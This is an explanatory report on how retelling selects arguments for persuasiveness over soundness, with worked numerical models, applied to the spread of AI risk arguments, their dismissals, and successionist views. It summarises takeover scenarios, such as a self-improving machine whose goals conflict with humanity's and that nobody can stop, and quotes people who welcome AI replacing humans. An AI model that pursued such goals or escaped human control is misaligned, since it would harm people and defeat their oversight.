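# Cultural selection of arguments for persuasiveness rather than truth

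## How retelling can favour persuasive arguments with nobody planning it

Cultural selection is the process by which some versions of an idea, song or recipe spread further than others because people remember them better, prefer them or have more occasion to repeat them. An argument can become very convincing without anyone planning it, because listeners pass on the versions that struck them and forget the rest. Biologists, anthropologists and psychologists have studied the process since the 1970s, long before writers on artificial intelligence began using it to explain their opponents' views. Some of these writers use it to explain why people believe that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and others to explain why people dismiss that danger.

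The advice never to buy a new car might start as the claim that new cars lose value faster in their first year than later, so a buyer who expects to sell within a few years will usually do better with a used one, depending on repair costs. That version is careful but hard to remember. Somebody repeats it at dinner as "a new car loses a fifth of its value the day you drive it home", because that is the part he remembers, and a month later one of the guests uses the same line on her brother. Another guest once heard the careful version from an accountant but has forgotten it. After some years of this, most people know only the short line, which usually persuades people when it comes up. The condition about selling within a few years has been lost, although it matters, because somebody who keeps a car for fifteen years has much less reason to care what it was worth after one.

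The car argument became more persuasive, meaning more likely to convince those who hear it, but it lost soundness, which depends on whether an argument's premises are true and support its conclusion. Every teller was honest, and none was trying to write a slogan.

Retelling can favour some versions of an argument over others, with nobody planning it, if three conditions hold. The versions have to differ, listeners have to pass on something like the version they heard, and some versions have to be retold more than others. Biologists call these conditions variation, heritability and differences in fitness. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives them as the conditions for Darwinian selection in any population that renews itself by reproduction. Where they hold, the mix of versions shifts towards those with the highest retelling rate, and in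 time the result can look designed. This report calls the process selection without a selector, and calls each wording of an argument a variant. Truth is not one of the conditions, so it matters only if true variants are retold more or less often than false ones.

### Memes, biased transmission and transformation

The best-known version of this idea comes from *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene* by the biologist Richard Dawkins (1976). He coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture, such as a tune, a catch-phrase or a belief, that passes from brain to brain by imitation. To explain why a belief lasts, he looked for features of the belief that get people to repeat it. His clearest example is the threat of hell fire, which is very effective at enforcing religious observance. Dawkins doubted that priests were clever enough to have invented it for that purpose. He thought it lasted because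 of its psychological impact, and became attached to belief in God because each idea helped the other survive. Later writers call such a set of mutually supporting ideas a memeplex.

Dawkins also gave an example of a variant that spread although nobody liked it better. Almost everyone now sings "for the sake of auld lang syne", where Robert Burns wrote "for auld lang syne". In a note to the 1989 edition, Dawkins guessed that the "s" and "k" sounds in "sake" carry across a crowded room, so a child who does not know the words picks up the wrong ones. A political slogan can likewise spread because it fits a headline or a placard, and its popularity is then weak evidence that it persuades anyone.

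He claimed less for memes than many of his readers have. In the same notes, he explains that he wanted to show that DNA need not be the only basis for Darwinian evolution, and that he was not sure whether human culture meets the requirements. The entry on cultural evolution in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists memetics among the sporadic attempts that achieved little, and traces the modern theory to two mathematical books of the 1980s, one of them by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1985).

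Boyd and Richerson's central notion is biased transmission, in which people are more likely to adopt some beliefs than others from those around them. They may favour a belief because successful people hold it, because most people hold it, or because of its content. The last of these, content bias, matters most for arguments. People remember and repeat some kinds of material, such as threats and vivid stories, more than others, and experimenters have measured this effect for threatening and negative content. People may also favour an argument because it relieves cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of doing one thing and believing another.

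The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected to the idea behind much of this account, that arguments are copied the way genes are. A listener hears some words, works out what the speaker probably meant, stores that, and later builds new sentences from it. Sperber and his co-authors give the example of a student taking notes from a lecturer who has misspelled a word on the board. The student writes the word correctly, so her notes differ from the original in a predictable direction. This kind of change is called transformation.

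Claidière and colleagues show how strong this effect can be with two pronunciations of "data", roughly "dar-ta" and "day-ta", in an imagined English-speaking town. They gave neither pronunciation an advantage in being copied. But people who heard "dar-ta" often said "day-ta", which fits English sound patterns better, and the reverse was rare. "Day-ta" started out very rare and settled at 86% of utterances.

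Selection is a difference in how often people repeat each variant, and transformation is a difference between what a person hears and what that person repeats. *Culture without copying or selection* (Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction between biased transmission, which makes some content more likely to be passed on, and transformation, which makes some content more likely to change in a particular direction. In the car example, the man who shortened the careful version to one line transformed it. Selection occurred when one guest repeated that line and another forgot the accountant's version.

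It can be impossible to tell from the overall trend whether a tradition changed because of whom people chose to copy or because of how they altered what they copied. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over twenty generations, with each learner picking up songs from five singers of the previous generation, and tracked how unpredictable the songs were. In the first run, learners preferred teachers with simple songs and reproduced those songs without bias. In the second, they chose teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, they preferred teachers with complicated songs but lost so much of the complexity in learning that the songs grew simpler anyway. The three curves look almost identical, although selection favoured complicated songs in the third run.

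An argument may become punchier over twenty years because audiences prefer punchier versions, or because each teller trims it a little, even though audiences would have accepted the long version just as readily. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to know both what people chose to pass on and how they changed it. Nettle describes one experiment, by Eriksson and Coultas, that measured both for disgusting stories. Participants were more willing to choose the more disgusting stories to read, and the versions they wrote out afterwards were also more disgusting than the ones they had received.

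Neither process requires anybody to lie. A liar knows that the claim is false. A propagandist may or may not know it, but chooses the wording for its effect and plans what the public should believe. In selection without a selector, every person in the chain may believe what he repeats. Individual tellers still have purposes. The dinner guest wants to win over her brother, and Claidière and colleagues grant that people often produce new cultural variants deliberately. But nobody intends the overall change that results. In practice, planned and unplanned processes mix. An advertising agency that tests forty slogans and keeps the best performer is selecting deliberately, and once the slogan is out, the public goes on choosing among misremembered versions of it. So an argument may have been through selection even if its supporters are sincere, and a suspiciously persuasive argument does not prove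 that anybody acted in bad faith.

### Do people copy ideas faithfully enough?

Dawkins admitted that he was "on shaky ground" about the fidelity of copying, because every scientist who hears an idea and passes it on is likely to change it somewhat. This is a serious objection to his account, since selection builds large effects out of small advantages kept over many rounds. If every listener rebuilds the argument, whatever made it persuasive may be lost. In laboratory chains, one person reads a story and reproduces it for the next, who reproduces that version for a third, and so on. According to Nettle, within a few links the result often bears little relation to the original story.

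Dawkins replied by counting as the meme only what all holders of an idea have in common, which excludes the differences between their versions by definition. This keeps the term but doesn't solve the problem. A better answer is that people seldom learn an argument from one source. They hear it five or ten times, and as Claidière and colleagues note, averaging over several sources, or attending to the same few favoured ones, can cancel out much of the random error. Writing also helps, because people quote, forward and link to arguments without altering a letter. A laboratory chain of stories recalled from memory is a poor model of that.

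Errors in retelling harm an argument's identity only if they make its versions drift apart. Acerbi and colleagues modelled 100 items placed at random on a square. At every step, 100 new items replaced them. Each new item was an inexact copy of an old one and tended to land somewhat nearer the centre. Every old item was equally likely to be copied, so there was no selection, yet the population still reached a stable state and stayed in it. In their models, faithful copying and selection can each contribute to stability, but neither is necessary.

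So ideas can take on a settled and apparently well-designed form without faithful copying. Selection then explains only part of that form, since much of it comes from what human minds find easy to rebuild. Mesoudi (2021) treats selection and reconstruction as dynamics that different schools have emphasised, and denies that culture must run on only one of them. Which one is at work matters less for arguments than it would for pottery. Arguments will drift towards whatever tellers find natural and convincing if tellers keep rebuilding them, and towards whatever listeners think worth repeating if listeners keep selecting them. In both cases, the resulting argument need not be sound.

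But the comparison with genes leaves out the checking people do when they argue. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, maintains that culture passes between people mainly through argumentation, deliberate communication and selective trust, and that the function of these may not be faithful reproduction. People ask for a missing premise, or decline to believe a speaker who has been wrong before. How well they check determines whether soundness helps a variant spread, and by how much.

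### Useful, persuasive and true

A practice can survive because it works, even if people's explanation for it is wrong. The standard example is the processing of bitter manioc, or cassava, a root that causes cyanide poisoning unless it is processed thoroughly. Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink, and leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking. Women spend about a quarter of the day on this work, and people who follow the method show no sign of chronic poisoning.

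The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who made the case well known in *The Secret of Our Success*, asks what would happen if a mother reasoned about the procedure for herself. She would probably conclude that its purpose was to remove the bitter taste. If she left out the laborious steps, she would find that boiling was enough to do that. Boiling also prevents acute symptoms such as diarrhoea, so her family would seem fine. The chronic poisoning would appear years or decades later, when she would have little chance of connecting it with the shorter recipe.

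The long procedure is useful, but the theory that it exists to remove bitterness is false, or at best a small part of the truth. The argument for the short cut is persuasive because it rests on observations that a careful person could check in her own kitchen, and nothing in her experience would contradict it for years. The mother who accepts it reasons better than her neighbours, in a way, but she poisons her children. Her neighbours avoid this because they learned the steps from their elders and did not ask for reasons.

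The case shows retelling at its best, and also why people cannot assume that an old and widespread argument is sound. Communities that dropped the steps fell ill, so the bad variants slowly disappeared. People therefore had good reason to trust the recipe, but not any particular explanation of it. Most arguments are not tested this way. Nobody falls ill from repeating or believing a bad argument about the economy of the next century. Without feedback, meaning events or experiments that show whether an argument's claims were right, which variants survive depends mainly on how people respond to hearing them.

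### A worked example

How far can vividness carry unsound arguments when people do care, at least a little, about soundness? The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, is a convenient tool for this, because it separates the selection part of a change from the transformation part. Adapted to arguments it reads:

change in the average of a trait = (covariance of retelling rate and trait ÷ mean retelling rate) + average change during retelling

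The retelling rate is the number of new tellings each present telling produces. The covariance is the average of rate times trait, minus the average rate times the average trait. It is positive when variants with more of the trait get more retellings. The second term measures transformation, weighting each variant by its retellings. Nettle, who applies the equation to culture, stresses that it is an identity, which expresses a past change as the sum of two causes but does not forecast the next change. Using it to forecast requires assuming that the rates stay the same.

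Suppose four variants of the car argument are going round. One is sound and vivid ("let someone else pay for the first year, if you sell often"), one is sound and dull (the accountant's version), one is unsound and vivid ("only fools buy new"), and one is unsound and dull. The invented rates below start at 0.4, with 0.2 added if the variant is sound and 1.0 if it is vivid, so these audiences reward vividness five times as much as soundness. For now, every retelling reproduces its variant exactly, which makes the second term zero.

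| Variant | Retelling rate | Equal start | After one round | Uneven start | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, vivid | 1.6 | 25% | 40% | 10% | 16% |
| Sound, dull | 0.6 | 25% | 15% | 40% | 24% |
| Unsound, vivid | 1.4 | 25% | 35% | 40% | 56% |
| Unsound, dull | 0.4 | 25% | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| All sound | | 50% | 55% | 50% | 40% |
| All vivid | | 50% | 75% | 50% | 72% |

With equal starting shares, the mean rate is 1.0. If sound variants score 1 and unsound ones 0, the average of rate times soundness is 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.55. Subtracting the mean rate times the mean soundness, 1.0 × 0.5, leaves a covariance of 0.05, so the share of sound variants rises by five points, from 50% to 55%. The same calculation for vividness gives a covariance of 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, so the share of vivid variants rises by 25 points, from 50% to 75%.

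The uneven start is perhaps more realistic. Sound variants still make up half of the total, but most of them are dull, because careful arguments come with qualifications, and most of the vivid variants are unsound. The average of rate times soundness is now 0.10 × 1.6 + 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.40, the covariance is −0.10, and the sound share drops to 40% in one round. If the rates hold, it falls to 33% in the second round and 31% in the third, then rises slowly and passes 50% in round eleven.

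Audiences preferred sound arguments to equally vivid unsound ones throughout. In every round, a sound vivid variant gets more retellings than an unsound vivid one, 1.6 against 1.4, and a sound dull variant gets more than an unsound dull one, 0.6 against 0.4. The sound share falls entirely because soundness and dullness go together. Splitting the covariance for the first round shows this. The reward for soundness contributes +5 points, as it did with equal shares, while the association between soundness and dullness contributes −15. The sound share begins to recover once the dull variants have nearly died out, because almost all the competition is then between vivid variants, and the small reward for soundness outweighs what remains of the association with dullness. If that reward were zero, the sound share would sink to 20% and stay there, since one in five of the vivid variants was sound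 at the start.

Whether sound arguments win among real audiences depends on how strongly those audiences reward soundness and whether sound arguments are in fact duller, and both are questions for experiment. The example assumes a reward for soundness, so it does not show that the truth wins in the end. Even with that reward, sound arguments may take a long time to win, since a round could be a day on social media or a decade of textbooks. The example also does not show that popular arguments tend to be bad. With the equal start, popularity was mild evidence of soundness from the first round on.

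The model also leaves out the invention of new variants. A writer who made the accountant's version vivid without spoiling it would raise the sound share more than several rounds of selection would. Nor does the model include people spoiling variants by accident, as happened to the car argument at dinner. Suppose that in one retelling out of five the sound vivid variant loses its condition ("if you sell often") and becomes the unsound vivid one. With the equal start, selection still adds five points to the sound share, but transformation takes away eight, so the share falls from 50% to 47%. At these rates, any loss above one retelling in eight outweighs the advantage of soundness, and sound variants eventually dwindle to almost nothing.

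The model also simplifies by giving each variant a fixed retelling rate. In practice, people tire of a striking line as they hear it again, and a variant surprises nobody once everyone has heard it. The most important simplification is that people in the model repeat what they hear but never argue with it. Nettle's example is a populist policy that appeals on first hearing but doesn't hold up under sustained argument. Whether it spreads depends on the ratio of reasoned conversations to sound-bites in a network, which a single retelling rate cannot capture. In a community that argues at length, what matters is the share of people who still hold the view after someone has objected to it.

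## The case that AI risk arguments spread because they are gripping

Some critics think that AI risk arguments, meaning arguments that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, win converts because people find them frightening, flattering and exciting. People who accept the conclusion usually argue for it at length, answer objections and write long replies to the replies. The critics think such long discussion doesn't protect the arguments from what happened to the advice about new cars, and makes matters worse by driving away everyone who has doubts.

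### Cegłowski's question

A well-known statement of this view is *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk that the software developer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb and published on his website, Idle Words. It responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, whose argument persuaded Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Cegłowski divides that argument into six premises: thinking minds exist; the brain is ordinary matter, so engineers could in principle reproduce what it does; minds far more capable than ours are possible; computers can still get much smaller and faster; an electronic mind would work at electronic speeds; and it would want to improve itself. Anyone who accepts all six should expect a machine that keeps redesigning itself until no human can stop it.

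He has eleven objections to this argument, many of which make their point with a joke. One is that Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, so a very clever machine on a server might not be able to talk people into much either. Cegłowski also gives reasons that would justify distrusting the argument even if he had no answer to it.

In his twenties he used to drive home through the forests of Vermont listening to a radio show about conspiracies, and he sometimes had to pull over because he was sure a UFO was about to abduct him. He learned that he was very easy to persuade, and he says AI scenarios give him the same feeling. The blogger Scott Alexander had made a similar discovery. As a young man he believed every crackpot history he read, then believed the rebuttal, until he noticed that the histories contradicted one another.

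Many believers in superintelligence are, in Cegłowski's phrase, "freakishly smart", and can out-argue almost anyone. They may be right, or something about very clever minds may make them both vulnerable to the idea and good at spreading it. He asks whether superintelligence is "just a memetic hazard", an idea that spreads easily and harms those who adopt it.

Listening to the arguments again would not settle this, and he uses a story to explain why. Visitors in funny robes knock on a door and announce that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare. A householder who takes the inside view asks how they know, can't find a flaw in their answers after an hour, and believes them completely. One who takes the outside view notices their robes, their remote compound and their habit of speaking in unison, and decides that they belong to a cult. The visitors have a brilliant argument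 for ignoring these signs, but it would persuade only someone who had already gone back to the inside view.

For AI, the most important of these outward signs is the likeness to religion. Believers imagine a machine that knows everything, can do anything, and will be either benevolent or a devil. People who would never accept a god can accept one they expect to build. The reward is eternal life, and Cegłowski counts four ways of getting it, including resurrection from other people's memories of the dead. Believers also feel they must act now because the fate of the world depends on it, and Cegłowski adds, "And of course, they need money!" He thinks arguments with this appeal are hard to get rid of once they take hold, and Dawkins thought something similar about hell fire. Some members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its time and money and has paid much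 attention to AI risk, have noticed the likeness in themselves. Many members pledge part of their income, keep special diets, attend large gatherings and read key texts by a recognised elite.

Another sign is the size of the stakes. Bostrom imagines so many future lives that their tears of joy, at one tear per life, could fill the oceans every second for an unimaginable length of time. A twenty-year-old programmer who accepts this has no rational excuse for working on malaria or poverty instead. She also gets the pleasure of believing that her own field is the most important in the world.

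Cegłowski comes closest to describing selection when he discusses status. Among enthusiasts, he says, more outlandish ideas bring more credibility because they show the courage to follow a train of thought to the end. If so, wilder versions of an argument will help their authors more than cautious ones, and the group's arguments will grow wilder even if nobody intends it. Experiments would normally stop this, but he called AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment", a claim that was easier to defend in 2016 than it is now.

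### Ancestry is not selection

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds six stages in most millenarian stories, in which a catastrophe is followed by a perfected world. The present is corrupt, a prophet gives warning, a time of trials follows, humanity comes close to destruction, a higher power intervenes, and utopia begins. In the AI version of the story, the human body is the corrupt thing, mass unemployment is the trial, a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with human values) threatens extinction, and the few researchers who solve that problem are the saviours. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of repressed ancient anxieties.

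But Thelot has to combine the views of people who disagree to fill all six stages. Optimists prophesy that AI will free us from our mortal bodies, while pessimists warn of extinction. Resemblance to this pattern is also a weak reason to ignore a warning. A hurricane forecast also has a warning, a time of trials, a rescue and a rebuilt town at the end.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) disputes that AI risk arguments descend from religious belief, because millenarians expect a permanent utopia rather than destruction, and expect Christ rather than technology to bring it about. Fear of technological doom also did not arrive with the Industrial Revolution. When Benjamin Franklin watched early hot-air balloons, he realised that air power would transform war, and he reacted with hope.

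*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) traces the ideas to more mixed origins. Some come from science fiction and from a wish for omnipotence and immortality that Grba calls infantile, but others come from mathematics and computing. John von Neumann considered and rejected the idea of runaway machine intelligence in the 1940s. Two decades later Jack Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing, described machines that improve themselves in an "intelligence explosion". By the late 1980s the inventor Raymond Kurzweil and others were turning this into the technological singularity, a point at which human and machine intelligence merge and progress becomes irreversible.

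These claims about ancestry could all be true without showing that AI risk arguments spread because they are gripping. Engineers today may spread an idea with religious roots because they find the reasoning good, and a thrilling idea may spread because it is thrilling even if it has no religious roots. A historian would have to show who borrowed what from whom to establish descent, since two groups can arrive at the same story separately if it comes easily to people. Establishing selection would require comparing the versions that people repeated with the versions they dropped.

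Thelot does not attempt that. Grba comes closer, suggesting that the appeal of science fiction can "sweeten" a concept, valid or not, so that people adopt it over the alternatives, and that eager media coverage adds sensationalism. This is plausible, because readers were choosing robot stories for their excitement long before any researcher borrowed from them, so a scenario taken from fiction would start out vivid. But Grba does not compare scenarios that caught on with scenarios that did not.

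### The drop-out effect

A group can also become sure of a false conclusion through a process, described by the economist Philip Trammell, that doesn't depend on religion or excitement. When people meet a surprising claim, they hear a first round of arguments, and those who are not impressed lose interest and leave. The rest raise objections and hear a second round, and more of them leave. This loss of doubters at each step of a long argument, called the drop-out effect, leaves a group that accepts every step.

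Suppose the case for AI risk has five steps: people can build machines more capable than themselves, they will build them, the machines will pursue their own goals, those goals will conflict with human ones, and nobody will be able to stop the machines. Suppose also that 1,000 people hear the first step, and that each step convinces 60% of those who hear it, whether or not it is true.

| Step | Hear it | Accept it | Leave |
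|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| 2 | 600 | 360 | 240 |
| 3 | 360 | 216 | 144 |
| 4 | 216 | 130 | 86 |
| 5 | 130 | 78 | 52 |

Only 78 people, or 7.8%, accept all five steps. The other 922 each disputed just one step, because they left at the first one that failed to convince them. If a believer meets someone who left at step two, the believer can truthfully reply that most people who heard that step accepted it, as did everyone who went on to study the subject. The believer can say the same to every other sceptic about the step where they left. The 78 can therefore feel that each objection to their view is a minority opinion, although more than nine in ten of the original hearers do not share it.

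The sceptics also appear to have fewer doubts than they do. If all 1,000 people heard the whole case, and accepting one step made nobody more likely to accept the next, about 78 would accept every step, about 259 would reject exactly one, and about 663 would reject two or more. So roughly seven in ten of those who left had a further objection that they never raised, because they never heard the step it applied to.

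If people who reject any step of an argument drop out, those who remain will all agree, whether or not the argument is sound. Suppose a sound step convinces 80% of hearers and an unsound one 40%. Of 1,000 people who hear a five-step argument, 328 would accept every step if all five were sound, and 164 would if one were unsound. Both groups would be unanimous, so an outsider could tell them apart only by knowing how many people heard the first step, which nobody counts. The same filtering happens in fields where the experts are right, since students who doubt the basics of a field seldom become experts in it.

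*In group “consensus” could just be selection effects*, a post by a participant in effective altruism discussions, raises the worry that selection effects could explain the consensus there. The arguments it lists are mostly qualitative, and include the claims that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, that machines with very different goals would seek the same kinds of power, and that future AI agents will have particular practical abilities. If no measurement settles a claim, agreement about it may reflect little more than who stayed in the discussions. The list also includes judgements about who should do the research, which insiders may base on whether a candidate has published other arguments they already accept.

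A commenter in an online discussion of Trammell's idea added that if an early step is bad, more people leave there, and fewer remain to criticise the later steps. The commenter compared this with advance-fee fraud, in which a swindler tells an obviously absurd story so that only gullible people reply.

The arithmetic supports the comparison only if the people who accept the bad first step are easier to convince in general, which is what the swindler counts on. Suppose step one convinces 20% of hearers instead of 60%, and those it convinces are no easier to persuade of the later steps. The number who dispute a later step falls from 522 to 174, but the number of believers falls in the same proportion, from 78 to 26, so there are still nearly seven such critics for each believer. If those who accept step one then accept each later step 80% of the time, the group ends up with 82 believers, slightly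 more than the original 78, and 118 critics of the later steps, less than a quarter of the original 522.

### Whether doom is a comfortable belief

Belief in catastrophe is unpleasant, but it may also have an appeal that leads some people to hold it without strong evidence. In the discussion under Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, one commenter reports a suggestion by the economist Tyler Cowen that part of the appeal of AI risk is the feeling of possessing a secret insight with high stakes. The commenter thinks this may be true of some people, but is clearly not the main reason for most of the thoughtful ones. Kulveit's essay itself is about a different set of ideas, which welcome the replacement of humanity by AI.

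The other remark came from a curator who had picked out the essay for the forum's readers. Thinking about their own case, the curator wondered whether a very high p(doom), the probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe, might be the comfortable belief. Further bad news hurts less when things already look hopeless. The curator thought it was still good to try, but one's own failure would no longer make the difference between a saved world and a lost one, which was "kind of a relief". The curator wasn't sure about this. Kulveit told another reader that he had concerns about the "doom memeplex", and that he had a bunch of notes on them but nothing near a draft.

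If the curator's suggestion is right, estimates of AI risk should pile up near the extremes, because someone at 50% gets neither the calm of dismissing the risk nor the resignation of expecting doom. But people might also give extreme estimates because they find one side's arguments very strong, so a pile-up alone would not show that comfort was the cause.

Others point to outside rewards. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, attributes well-informed people's worries partly to "incentives for doomsaying" and describes AI takeover scenarios as owing less to science than to science fiction. DeepLearning.AI teaches people to use AI, so it has an incentive to play down these worries.

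### How well the case holds up

Critics have named many features that could make AI risk arguments appealing, but they have not measured how much any of them helped the arguments spread. To do that, they would need to find versions of the argument with and without a given feature, such as the promise of immortality, and see which ones people repeated. They would also need to explain why other gripping ideas about the end of the world have won few converts among computer scientists.

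A real danger would show several of the same signs. In 1945, physicists preparing to test the atomic bomb asked whether it might set the atmosphere on fire. Very clever people were urgently asking about the end of the world, and Cegłowski, who opens his talk with this example, calls their concern legitimate. They analysed the problem and found a satisfactory margin of safety. He trusts their answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, but he thinks our understanding of the mind is about where alchemy was in the seventeenth century. That is a reason to doubt anyone's confident predictions about AI, including reassuring ones, whether or not the people making them seem like a cult.

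*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists more than a dozen gaps in the usual case for AI risk. It was published on the website of AI Impacts, a project that studies the risks. Grace divides the case into three claims: superhuman systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, and such systems could take control of the future. She finds gaps in all three. One would not expect believers to list these weak points themselves if the arguments had only carried them away.

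Grace argues that a machine can be good at bringing about a result without pursuing it by every available means, so demand for useful machines may not produce ruthless ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that a face without a nose also looks wrong, but systems that learn to generate faces from many photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. She also rewrites the whole argument, replacing AI with corporations. They too have goals that differ from human goals and abilities beyond any individual's, but few people expect them to end the world. She concludes that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", but does not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

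This is evidence against the idea that nobody inside the group examines the later steps. It is weaker evidence against the drop-out effect, which concerns how many critics remain, not whether any do. Grace listed the gaps that occurred to her before she reviewed what others had written, and she acknowledges that some may have answers she hasn't read. But her outline of the case came from "countless conversations in the AI risk community", and she could still find this many gaps after them.

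Some campaigners think the central claim of AI risk arguments is unusually hard to pass on. One organiser who welcomes new volunteers to a group that wants to pause AI development has observed that people often agree that the world could end, then carry on speaking and acting as if it couldn't. Popular stories about the apocalypse avoid the idea too. Religious versions end with a new world, and films follow the survivors. On this account, even activists tend to picture a last-minute rescue. Few people internalise the possibility without much effort, and some who do are overwhelmed by it.

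This evidence is anecdotal, and the explanation is convenient for a campaigner, who can use it to treat unconvinced listeners as avoiding the truth. But it fits part of what the critics say, since the religious package Cegłowski describes includes a saviour and eternal life. If he and the organiser are both right, people should be more likely to retell versions in which a few clever people save everyone at the last minute than a version in which everybody dies. Critics who explain the spread of AI risk by how thrilling it is would then have to specify which version they mean.

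Cegłowski's talk is very funny, so it is open to the same charge of spreading by its appeal. He retells Bostrom's argument as the story of a robot that improves its jokes over a weekend until humanity laughs itself to death, and says he wants to "vaccinate" his audience. One of his eleven objections is that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they can't hope to write a stable morality into a machine that keeps redesigning itself. It is a good line, but if anyone does build such a machine, the difficulty he describes is a reason to worry.

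In June 2026, nearly ten years after Cegłowski's talk, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* presented it in three short paragraphs. The article keeps "Religion 2.0", the "nerd Apocalypse", the comparison of AI risk with string theory, and Hawking's cat. It leaves out the six premises and the examples of the atmosphere and the visitors in robes. Cegłowski used the cat to question whether a clever machine without a body could get people to do what it wants, but the article uses it to argue that intelligence is not "a single dial you can crank".

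## The case that arguments dismissing or welcoming AI risk spread because they are comforting

Jokes give people one reason to repeat a dismissal, meaning an argument that the risk from AI is negligible, confused or a distraction, and relief may give them another. Someone who builds advanced AI for a living and thinks it could kill everyone has a strong motive to believe otherwise. Jan Kulveit develops this idea in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an October 2025 essay mainly about the view that the replacement of humanity by AI would be good, deserved or inevitable. He believes successionism is false and dangerous, but he asks why it might spread whether or not it is true.

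### How tension could favour some ideas

Kulveit starts from predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. An idea can help by predicting well (this kind of cloud brings rain), by guiding action (hit the rock here and it breaks), or by relieving cognitive dissonance when two of a person's beliefs clash. Kulveit argues that when many people feel the same clash, they will be receptive to any idea that removes it.

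People produce these ideas without planning to, by recombining things they have heard. Now and then a combination relieves the tension, so it spreads even if it is false or does them no good in the long run. No one chooses which ideas spread; that depends on the relief they bring, as it depended on vividness in the car argument. Kulveit is confident that if the tension is strong enough, some ideology will appear to relieve it, and that the only question is which one.

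He finds five sources of tension around AI. Most people who make AI more capable know the basic argument that humans would probably lose control of much more powerful minds, which conflicts with the wish almost everyone has to be the hero of their own story. It is sad to think that machines may make human skill and achievement matter less, even if nobody dies. Extinction is dreadful to think about. People also want to be on the winning side, so they feel pressure to embrace whatever looks inevitable. And they have learned from the last few centuries that technology generally makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the next technology may cause human extinction.

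To relieve all of this, a story would have to let people believe that they are heroes for working on AI, that they are on the right side of history, and that the future will be good. Kulveit mentions several ordinary justifications that go part of the way, including that it's better if the good guys build powerful AI first, that people who care about safety have to stay close to the work, and that the risk is not that high. The last is a dismissal, and he doesn't analyse it at length.

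Believing that the risk is low removes guilt and dread, but a person who believes it can still be sad about becoming obsolete. Successionism relieves that sadness too, by making replacement something to be proud of. If relief alone decided which ideas spread, successionism should be the more common of the two, but Kulveit himself calls it the less common outcome. Presumably most people won't accept the end of humanity just to feel better, so a full account would have to consider what makes an idea hard to accept as well as what feelings it relieves.

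### The old ideas successionists reuse

Kulveit expects people to build these stories from ideas already in circulation, which he sorts into four groups. The first makes humanity seem less worth preserving. His example is a tweet by Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, saying that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth. The second raises the status of machines, as the roboticist Hans Moravec did by calling them "mind children", which makes them humanity's heirs. The third presents the outcome as destiny. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil wrote that people can only choose between hastening this technological revolution and waiting for others to start it. The fourth consists of ideas that glorify power. The investor Marc Andreessen reworked a passage by Filippo Marinetti, founder of Futurism and co-author of the Fascist Manifesto, to demand that technology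 be a violent assault on the unknown. Kulveit adds that chatbots can now spread such ideas too.

These quotations show that the component ideas exist, but not that anybody combined them to feel better. Using one of the ideas doesn't make a writer a successionist, since a forecaster can think a change is inevitable and still regret it.

Some people do want AI to replace humanity. In September 2025 Faggella hosted an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) recounts his argument. He argues that the capacity for experience may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity now carries it. If AI could carry it much further, and feel kinds of bliss that people cannot imagine, then people should let it. Over drinks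 afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that humans need not survive, because AI systems learn from human text and so the human spirit would live on in them.

Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. But attending doesn't imply agreement, and one of the speakers, former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Some guests were transhumanists, who want to use technology to change the human species and keep some version of it going. It's unclear how many people hold the stronger view. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also describes succession as an idea gaining momentum, but it appears to rely on the same reporter for this. It adds that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction.

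In their plainest forms, successionism and dismissal of AI risk conflict. A successionist can accept nearly everything in an AI risk argument, including the prediction that machines will take over, and disagree only about whether that would be bad. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible expects no takeover. If both views spread because they comfort people, they comfort them in different ways.

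### An earlier account of the sceptics

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who calls the risk undeniable, tries to explain why people dismiss it. He points out that a developer's career, funding and stock options may depend on AI research continuing unhindered, and he compares the industry with the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. He also blames optimism bias, the tendency to think bad things are more likely to happen to other people. And he quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum, who suggests that the prospect of smarter machines threatens people's sense of their own worth, so some will reject information about it even if it is true.

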